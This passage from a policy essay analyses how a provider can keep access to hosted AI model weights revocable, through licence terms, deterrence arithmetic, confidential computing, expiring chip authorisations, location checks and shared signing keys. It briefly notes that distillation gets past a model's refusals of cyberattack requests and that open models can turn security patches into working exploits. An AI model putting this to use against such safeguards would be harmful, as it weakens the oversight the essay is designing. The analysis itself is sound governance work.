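Some open-weight licences give the developer almost nothing to terminate. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. The research group Epoch AI lists most leading open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, as unrestricted, and a few, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, as open for restricted use. Meta's Llama licences are stricter. If Meta terminates the agreement over a breach, the user must stop using the model and delete it.

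Such a clause binds whoever accepted the licence. Someone who got the files from a friend may never have accepted it, so the developer would have to rely on some other right, such as copyright. It is doubtful that copyright protects weights, because the numbers come from a training process rather than a human author's choices. Governments face a similar difficulty. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

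A provider of hosted weights is in a better legal position, because it knows the operator and has a contract with it. They could agree to settle disputes by arbitration, and courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under the 1958 New York Convention. An award of money could hurt the operator, especially if the contract made it forfeit a large deposit when a copy turned up. An order to delete the weights would be less useful, because someone would have to find the copies, and a government that wanted the model could refuse to let anyone look.

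Terminating a licence works best against respectable users. A hospital could not easily run an unlicensed model for years, because its auditors, insurers and software suppliers would ask about it. Unlicensed use is harder to detect in a criminal group, which has no auditors, or an intelligence service, which does not publish its software licences. Termination may therefore stop hospitals from summarising records without stopping the dangerous uses that a safety measure should prevent.

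### The compliance rule with a retained copy

A retained copy also weakens the threat of exclusion. The rule C < q × T × (V − A) treats the best alternative as worth the same every year, but a copy loses value over time, so its value has to go in separately for each year. For three years of exclusion, with *R* as the value of the copy, *q* still the chance of punishment and *V* the yearly value of access, complying pays when

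C < q × [(V − R₁) + (V − R₂) + (V − R₃)]

Suppose current access is worth 100 a year and the copy is worth 100, 80 and 60 in successive years. Exclusion then costs the recipient nothing in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, or 60 in total. Without a copy or any other alternative, it would cost 300. If *q* is 0.5, the most the recipient should pay to comply falls from 150 to 30. (If an open-weight model or a rival supplier offers something better than the copy, its value replaces *R* for that year.)

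Most of the loss comes late in an exclusion, so having a copy removes nearly all the force of a short one. A suspension of a few weeks would barely affect a recipient with a recent copy. If the copy's value falls to 40 and then 20 in the next two years, the recipient would lose 200 over five years of exclusion, and should give up as much as 100 to avoid a 50 per cent chance of that loss.

On the same figures, even an honest operator has a reason to make a copy. A copy would reduce the cost of a three-year exclusion by 240. If the operator has a 20 per cent chance of losing access because of a diplomatic quarrel, the copy is worth 48 as insurance. If the chance is 1 per cent, it is worth only 2.4, and few managers would risk the contract for that. A grantor that withdraws access for political reasons therefore encourages copying, the one breach it cannot reverse. AGOA exporters cannot store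 up duty-free entry in the same way, beyond rushing out a few months' orders.

### How fast a copy ages

One obvious objection is that AI improves so quickly that an old copy soon loses its value. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are eight points apart, so at that rate a copy of today's best model would fall behind by well over that gap in a year. Progress has not always been this fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before.

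The table shows how the threat changes with the pace of progress, assuming that 14 points of progress reduce the value of the copy by 20. The last row is for a recipient whose work gains little from newer models. All cases use three years of exclusion and a *q* of 0.5.

| Case | Value of the copy in years 1, 2 and 3 | Cost of exclusion | Most the recipient should pay to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
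| No copy | 0, 0, 0 | 300 | 150 |
| Frontier advances 7 points a year | 100, 90, 80 | 30 | 15 |
| Frontier advances 14 points a year | 100, 80, 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Frontier advances 28 points a year | 100, 60, 20 | 120 | 60 |
| Copy used only for record summaries | 100, 98, 96 | 6 | 3 |

Fast progress helps the grantor but may make little difference to the operator. A model that summarises a patient's record well in 2026 will do so just as well in 2028, and a newer model may be only slightly better at it.

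Freely available models also catch up with the copy. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best of them four months behind the closed frontier on average in the first part of 2026, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind when it tested the model in April. *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide because developers cannot train on questions they have not seen. So for four to ten months, a stolen copy of the newest model is better than anything its holder could legally download, and after that it adds little.

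### Scarce chips and later models

Large models also need expensive hardware. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes an analyst saying that running K3 well takes racks of chips that cost $4 million to $6 million each. Many countries lack such hardware. A study that Gomes cites found public cloud regions with suitable chips in only 30 countries.

A shortage of chips would stop many thieves from offering a stolen model to the public, but it would not stop the operator, which already has the chips it needed to host the model. A shortage also limits how many people can use a copy at once, but it does much less to limit what one person can do with it, because small-scale misuse needs far fewer chips. AISI tests models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt cost an estimated $46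 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Running costs are also falling. The price of answers as good as those of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford University figures that Gomes cites. Much of that fall came from newer, smaller models reaching the same standard, so the cost of running an old copy falls much more slowly.

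Refusing to supply later models is a more serious threat, at least to companies that compete at the frontier. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. It clearly did not think the answers it already had were enough. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That estimate concerns chips, but shows the same dependence on continuing supply.

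A company that gives its weights away can preserve some of this influence. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies keep customers dependent by giving away the weights and selling the technology around them. If the cloud operator bought maintenance and spare parts from the provider, a cut-off would hurt more. But the operator is not competing with anyone, and its hospitals could manage with the same model for years.

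### Why an old copy may be dangerous enough

All three replies are about how useful a copy is compared with newer models. But someone who wants to cause harm only needs a model good enough to get past a particular target's defences, even if better models exist. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber skills in October 2026, but Epoch AI found that it could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

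AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. It measured the gap at four to seven months for two recent open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber skills matched those of a closed model released four months earlier, which is consistent with AISI's lower figure. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports two private security evaluations that put GLM-5.2 level with leading American models.

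If thieves stole the newest closed model on the day of its release, defenders would have no preparation time. A yearly review could not help them, because the average wait for a penalty under AGOA's timetable is about 242 days. That is longer than seven months (about 213 days), so the most dangerous period would usually be over before the penalty began.

The period may be longer for the most dangerous skills. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found K3 well below the newest frontier models, even though the American agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on Fable 5's answers. One possible reason is that Fable 5's safeguards block requests resembling cyberattacks. A distiller can learn only from the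 answers the model gives, whereas someone with the weights has all of the model's skills. This is a good reason to prefer API access, even though an API cannot prevent distillation.

An old model becomes somewhat less dangerous as software makers fix the flaws it can find. The danger falls most slowly where people install the fixes late. Hospitals, for example, often run old software because staff are reluctant to interrupt a working scanner.

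### Why the first grant matters most

Withdrawal could protect against misuse of the weights by deterring a breach or containing one. If the recipient keeps a copy, withdrawal deters less and cannot contain a breach, so most of the protection has to come from deciding whether to hand over the weights.

That decision also affects more people than a decision to admit a country to AGOA. Kenya's shirts remain eligible if Rwanda breaks a condition, but if thieves copy a model from one operator, every other operator's security becomes nearly pointless because the thieves already have the weights. Suppose a provider delivers the same weights to ten operators, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of letting a copy escape. The chance of at least one escape in three years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent, and expelling the responsible operator afterwards would not recover the copy.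 Admitting only five operators would reduce the chance to about 26 per cent, as would keeping all ten but halving each one's yearly risk to 1 per cent.

Later reviews still have some value because reviewers can find weak security before a copy leaks and decide who should receive the next model. But delivering the next model is also irreversible, and an operator's good record with an old model that few people wanted to steal is weak evidence of how it would guard the new one.

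The main argument against being strict at the start is that refusal may make matters worse. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards informal channels and providers outside Western rules. If a provider refuses the operator's request, the operator could download K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July, and run it without any incident reports or visits from evaluators. That is a real drawback, though K3 would lack the abilities that only the newest closed models have.

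The provider could instead hand over a less dangerous model. It could test its older models against the best open-weight ones and host one that is no better at anything dangerous, most likely a model from the previous year. Patient records could stay in the country and the hospitals would get good summaries, while a theft would give criminals little they could not already download. The newest model would stay on the provider's own computers, at least until hardware can reliably stop a copy from running anywhere else.

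## Technical means of keeping access revocable

Engineers have proposed several ways to make a hosted model stop working unless someone keeps renewing its permission. The four measures below serve different purposes, and a careful provider would want more than one.

| Measure | Who holds the keys | What a suspension does, and how fast | Main assumption | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-run servers in the recipient's building | The provider | Stops the service within minutes if the connection works | The host government leaves the machines alone | On sale |
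| Confidential computing | The provider holds the key to the weights, and each chip holds its own identity key | Stops the model at its next request for a key | The chip can keep secrets from the people who own it | On sale, but weaker against physical attack |
| Chip-level licensing | Whoever signs the authorisations | Stops the chip when its current authorisation runs out | Nobody can alter the chip's clock, counter or signature check | Designs |
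| Location checks | Each chip holds an identity key, and the checker runs the servers | Nothing by itself, but can reveal within a day that a chip has moved | The identity key stays inside the chip | Early commercial use |

### Servers the provider runs itself

The simplest measure, which needs no new technology, is for the provider to put its own locked servers in the operator's data centre and manage them on site or over the internet. The provider keeps the administrator passwords and the keys that unlock the disks, while the operator supplies the building, electricity and cooling. Hospitals send requests over a national network, so patient records stay in the country. Google has offered its Gemini models on servers in customers' own data centres since 2025.

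The provider suspends the operator by sending a command that stops the service. The command cannot reach disconnected servers, so they should also shut down automatically after a set period without contact. If that period were an hour, any cable fault lasting longer would cut off the hospitals. Two weeks would protect the hospitals from nearly all faults, but would also let a hostile operator keep using the servers for two weeks after disconnecting them.

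The Biden administration's abandoned rule on model weights set security conditions for approved data centres abroad that ran controlled models. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the rule would have let users reach the weights only through a narrow interface, so that even a rogue employee with physical access could not steal them.

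Provider-run hosting depends on the operator's government respecting the provider's property. If police escort the provider's staff out of the building, a locked server cabinet will delay access to the weights only briefly. The weights therefore need protection that still works after the provider loses physical control of the servers.

### Weights that only approved hardware can read

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a processor, which even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. For the operator, it would work like this:

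1. The provider encrypts the weights and delivers the files, which are useless without a key.
2. When a server starts, its chips produce a signed report of their identity and the software they have loaded. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The provider's key server checks the signature and compares the software with the approved version.
4. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only those chips can read.
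5. The chips decrypt the weights inside their protected memory and begin answering requests.

If an engineer had switched off a safeguard, the report would no longer match and the key would not be sent. Attestation could thus check one of the operator's safety terms automatically at every startup. The same protection can also hide patient records from the provider, which can reassure the hospitals. But a provider that cannot read the requests cannot check them for misuse, so a filter inside the protected software would have to do that and pass on only what looked suspicious.

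A provider suspends the operator by refusing the key. A server that already has the key could keep running for months, so the approved software should have to request a new one at intervals and erase the old one if the provider refuses.

This technology has improved quickly. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, which ruled out the largest models. Intel now lists attestation for both single chips and groups of chips on the H100 and the newer B200, both from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* says the procedure for one chip is the same on both, so a provider would not need to rewrite its software when the operator bought newer machines.

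Physical protection is less advanced, and the operator's engineers have access to the machines every day. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access could extract the identity keys stored on chips. If they did, a chip's identity would no longer be good evidence of where the weights are going.

Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. The design would be open to inspection so that rival states could trust it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers additions to existing machines as well as hardware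 built in from the start.

FlexHEG is still a proposal. Its designers are confident some version is feasible, but say a very high standard of physical security could take several years. They expect early systems to rely on locks, cameras, and seals that show tampering. For a hospital service, those measures may be enough to stop a curious engineer, but they are a poor defence against a government that controls the building.

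### Authorisations that run out

Under chip-level licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid authorisation, a small signed file that names the chip and sets a limit. The chip checks the signature, runs until it reaches the limit, and then stops or slows down until a new file arrives. Petrie and colleagues call the file an operating licence, a term they take from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Others call the method offline licensing.

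The owner of a chip ultimately controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore regard refusing to renew a chip's authorisation as the only reliable kind of remote off switch. An owner who blocks all messages from the licensing authority also blocks the next authorisation.

The limit can be a date or an amount of work. A date requires a clock that the owner cannot change, whereas a work limit needs only a reliable counter. At 100,000 requests a day, an authorisation for three million requests would last 30 days, or 60 at half that rate. A chip left idle could keep its allowance for years. A work limit therefore caps how much a suspended operator can still do with the model, but not when. A provider worried about a single dangerous request would also want an expiry date.

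Chip-level licensing alone leaves a serious gap, because it controls chips rather than weights. If an unencrypted copy of the model leaks, it will run on any suitable chip that does not require authorisation. The provider also needs to encrypt the weights so that only licensed chips can decrypt them.

The combination would restore most of the threat that a retained copy removes. In the earlier example, a recipient excluded for three years loses 300 without a copy but only 60 with one. If the hardware has a 90 per cent chance of preventing a usable copy, the expected loss is 276 (0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 60). At a 50 per cent chance of punishment, the recipient should then give up at most 138 to comply, compared with 30 if it is sure to have a copy and 150 if it is sure not to. Imperfect protection can still deter a breach, although it cannot control a copy once the recipient has it.

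Licensing may not need new chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver by updating a chip's firmware, the basic software built into a device. Petrie estimates that existing chips could support it within a year if they have three fairly common features: a check that firmware is genuine, a block on returning to older firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off.

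Nvidia did not adopt the idea within that year. In December 2025 it said that its AI chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends periodic authorisation, but concedes that firmware measures will not be perfectly secure and aims only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That aim is sensible for chips, because smugglers' customers lose most of their computing power if nine in ten chips stop working, but a single working copy of a stolen model may be enough to do the damage.

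### Location checks

A provider also needs to know that the operator's chips are still where it approved them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,800 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most 900 kilometres away. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

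Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that timed signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. A check could show that the operator's chips had not gone abroad, but it could miss a move to an intelligence agency across the city. It also does not reveal who is using a chip. CSET finds timed signals more cost-effective than inspections and recommends adding a small number of inspections, which would help detect a move within the city.

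Location checks are already becoming a condition of access to chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the free tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins or what happens to a company that refuses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a similar condition for cloud providers in that region that want official partner status. The cloud operator could soon face such a condition from its chip supplier, regardless of what its model provider requires.

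Congress is also close to acting. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cleared the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to join the annual defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) says he had not signalled support for them before. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not done so by 4 December.

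The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that occasional on-site audits could satisfy this requirement, and that any stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

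Even then, the act would not create expiring authorisations. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing stops a device from working outside a permitted area. A provider that wants authorisations to expire will have to write expiry into its contract and find hardware that supports it.

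In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account more believable.

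### A 30-day authorisation for the operator

Suppose the operator passes its yearly review and the provider delivers encrypted weights. During the approved year, a licensing server issues authorisations that each let the operator's chips run the model for 30 days. The chips fetch a new one every 23 days, so if a cable breaks, they can keep running the model for at least another week. The next review, at the end of the year, determines whether the authorisations continue.

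If a serious incident occurs in between, the provider first sends an ordinary stop command, which ends a cooperative operator's service within minutes. If the operator blocks the command, the server issues no more authorisations and the chips stop after 7 to 30 days, or 18.5 on average. The longest delay is about a fourteenth of AGOA's 424 days.

Both figures count from when the grantor learns of the breach, so the provider still needs audits and petitions. Thirty days is also far too long to prevent a theft that takes an afternoon, so the encryption has to work from the first day.

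A shorter authorisation would stop the chips sooner. If it lasted one day, an uncooperative operator could keep using the chips for only a day, but a two-day cable fault would also stop the summaries. The operator wanted to host the model partly to avoid such failures, so a month is a reasonable compromise.

Unlike a country's place in AGOA, an authorisation ends if officials do nothing. The server should therefore renew it automatically throughout the approved year and during the 60-day extension for late audits. Ending renewals early should require a recorded decision.

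### Guaranteed notice for the hospitals

The hospitals need more warning than the operator does. The provider could give the chips a second authorisation for an older model that is no more dangerous than models anyone can download. If this authorisation lasts 90 days and the chips renew it every 30, the hospitals will always have at least 60 days left, the same as AGOA's notice period. The provider could not shorten that time, since a chip would continue to accept an authorisation it already held.

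The guarantee has to cover a model rather than a type of customer, because a chip cannot detect whether a request comes from a hospital or a ministry. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the wider problem that hardware cannot detect what people do with the results. For example, a chip used to search a program for flaws cannot determine whether somebody means to repair or exploit them.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a stronger guarantee, which they compare to a bill of rights. Authorities could sign certain tasks as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards, and the chips would then always perform them, even without a current licence. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in such a permission, and people may discover how dangerous a model is only long after its release. Little would be lost by permanently permitting an old model that criminals can already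 download, but doing the same for a frontier model would give up the power to withdraw access, which was the reason for the licensing scheme.

### Who signs the authorisations

If the provider alone signs licences, its government can order it to stop, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. An operator seeking more protection would want several parties to share the power to sign. Petrie and colleagues consider schemes that require a licence from any one of a group of governments, and others that require all or most of them to sign. The first kind makes withdrawal very difficult, because a single friendly government can keep the chips running. If all must sign, any one of them can switch the chips off by refusing to sign.

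A compromise would give keys to five parties and require three signatures to keep the service running. The five might be the provider, the American government, the operator's government, an independent technical body and a third government that both sides trust. Washington and the provider could not stop the service unless one other party agreed, and the operator's government could not keep it running without the support of two others. The American government might well refuse to license the export on those terms, since it could be outvoted on its own national security. It might accept them for the older model, where being outvoted would do it little harm.

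Shared keys also protect against theft. Somebody who stole a lone signing key could authorise chips indefinitely unless the provider replaced the key on every machine, including those of an operator that did not want the replacement. If each of five keys has an independent 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that thieves get at least three is about 1 in 13,000. The risk is higher if all five holders use the same software, because one flaw could expose every key. The provider should also keep the key that decrypts the weights separate, so that a thief who can forge authorisations still cannot read the model.

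### Older chips, off switches and other suppliers

Many chips already in use lack the features that any licensing scheme would need. This is a smaller problem for the provider than for a government that wants to control every chip, because the provider can refuse to send weights to machines that fail its checks. Older chips become a threat mainly if someone obtains an unencrypted copy of the weights. Some chips are already beyond any government's supervision. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in about eight months.

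Nvidia's objection applies to new chips as well. In August 2025 the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ...", because these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Expiry avoids part of the problem, because hackers have no stop command to send. But a hacker who disabled the licensing server could still stop every chip that depended on it once the authorisations ran out. The reserve of a week or more gives the provider time to restore the server, and a second server in another country would also help.

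The operator's government may worry more about Washington than about the hacker. The operator's present API access can already be shut off from abroad, and much faster, so 30-day authorisations would be an improvement. But they would be a step backwards if they covered everything the chips did, because the hospitals' backup might be an open-weight model on the same machines, and it would stop when the chips did. The authorisation should therefore cover only the provider's models and leave the chips free to run anything else. This would give up some control over models stolen from other companies, but the hospitals could still use their backup during a dispute.

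Buyers who dislike the terms may turn to Chinese suppliers, which will probably be available whatever Washington does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that allowing sales of American chips to China does not appear to have altered the country's push to build its own AI technology. But a condition can also attract customers if it gets them something they could not otherwise have. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive whose company supplies AI servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American export rules were "another hurdle" but that he would gladly adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if it helped to win approval.

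Tracking is a much milder condition than an expiring authorisation, though, and the operator could still run Kimi K3 on chips that need no authorisation. To compete, the provider would have to offer a model clearly better at the hospitals' work, along with maintenance and a written promise of notice.
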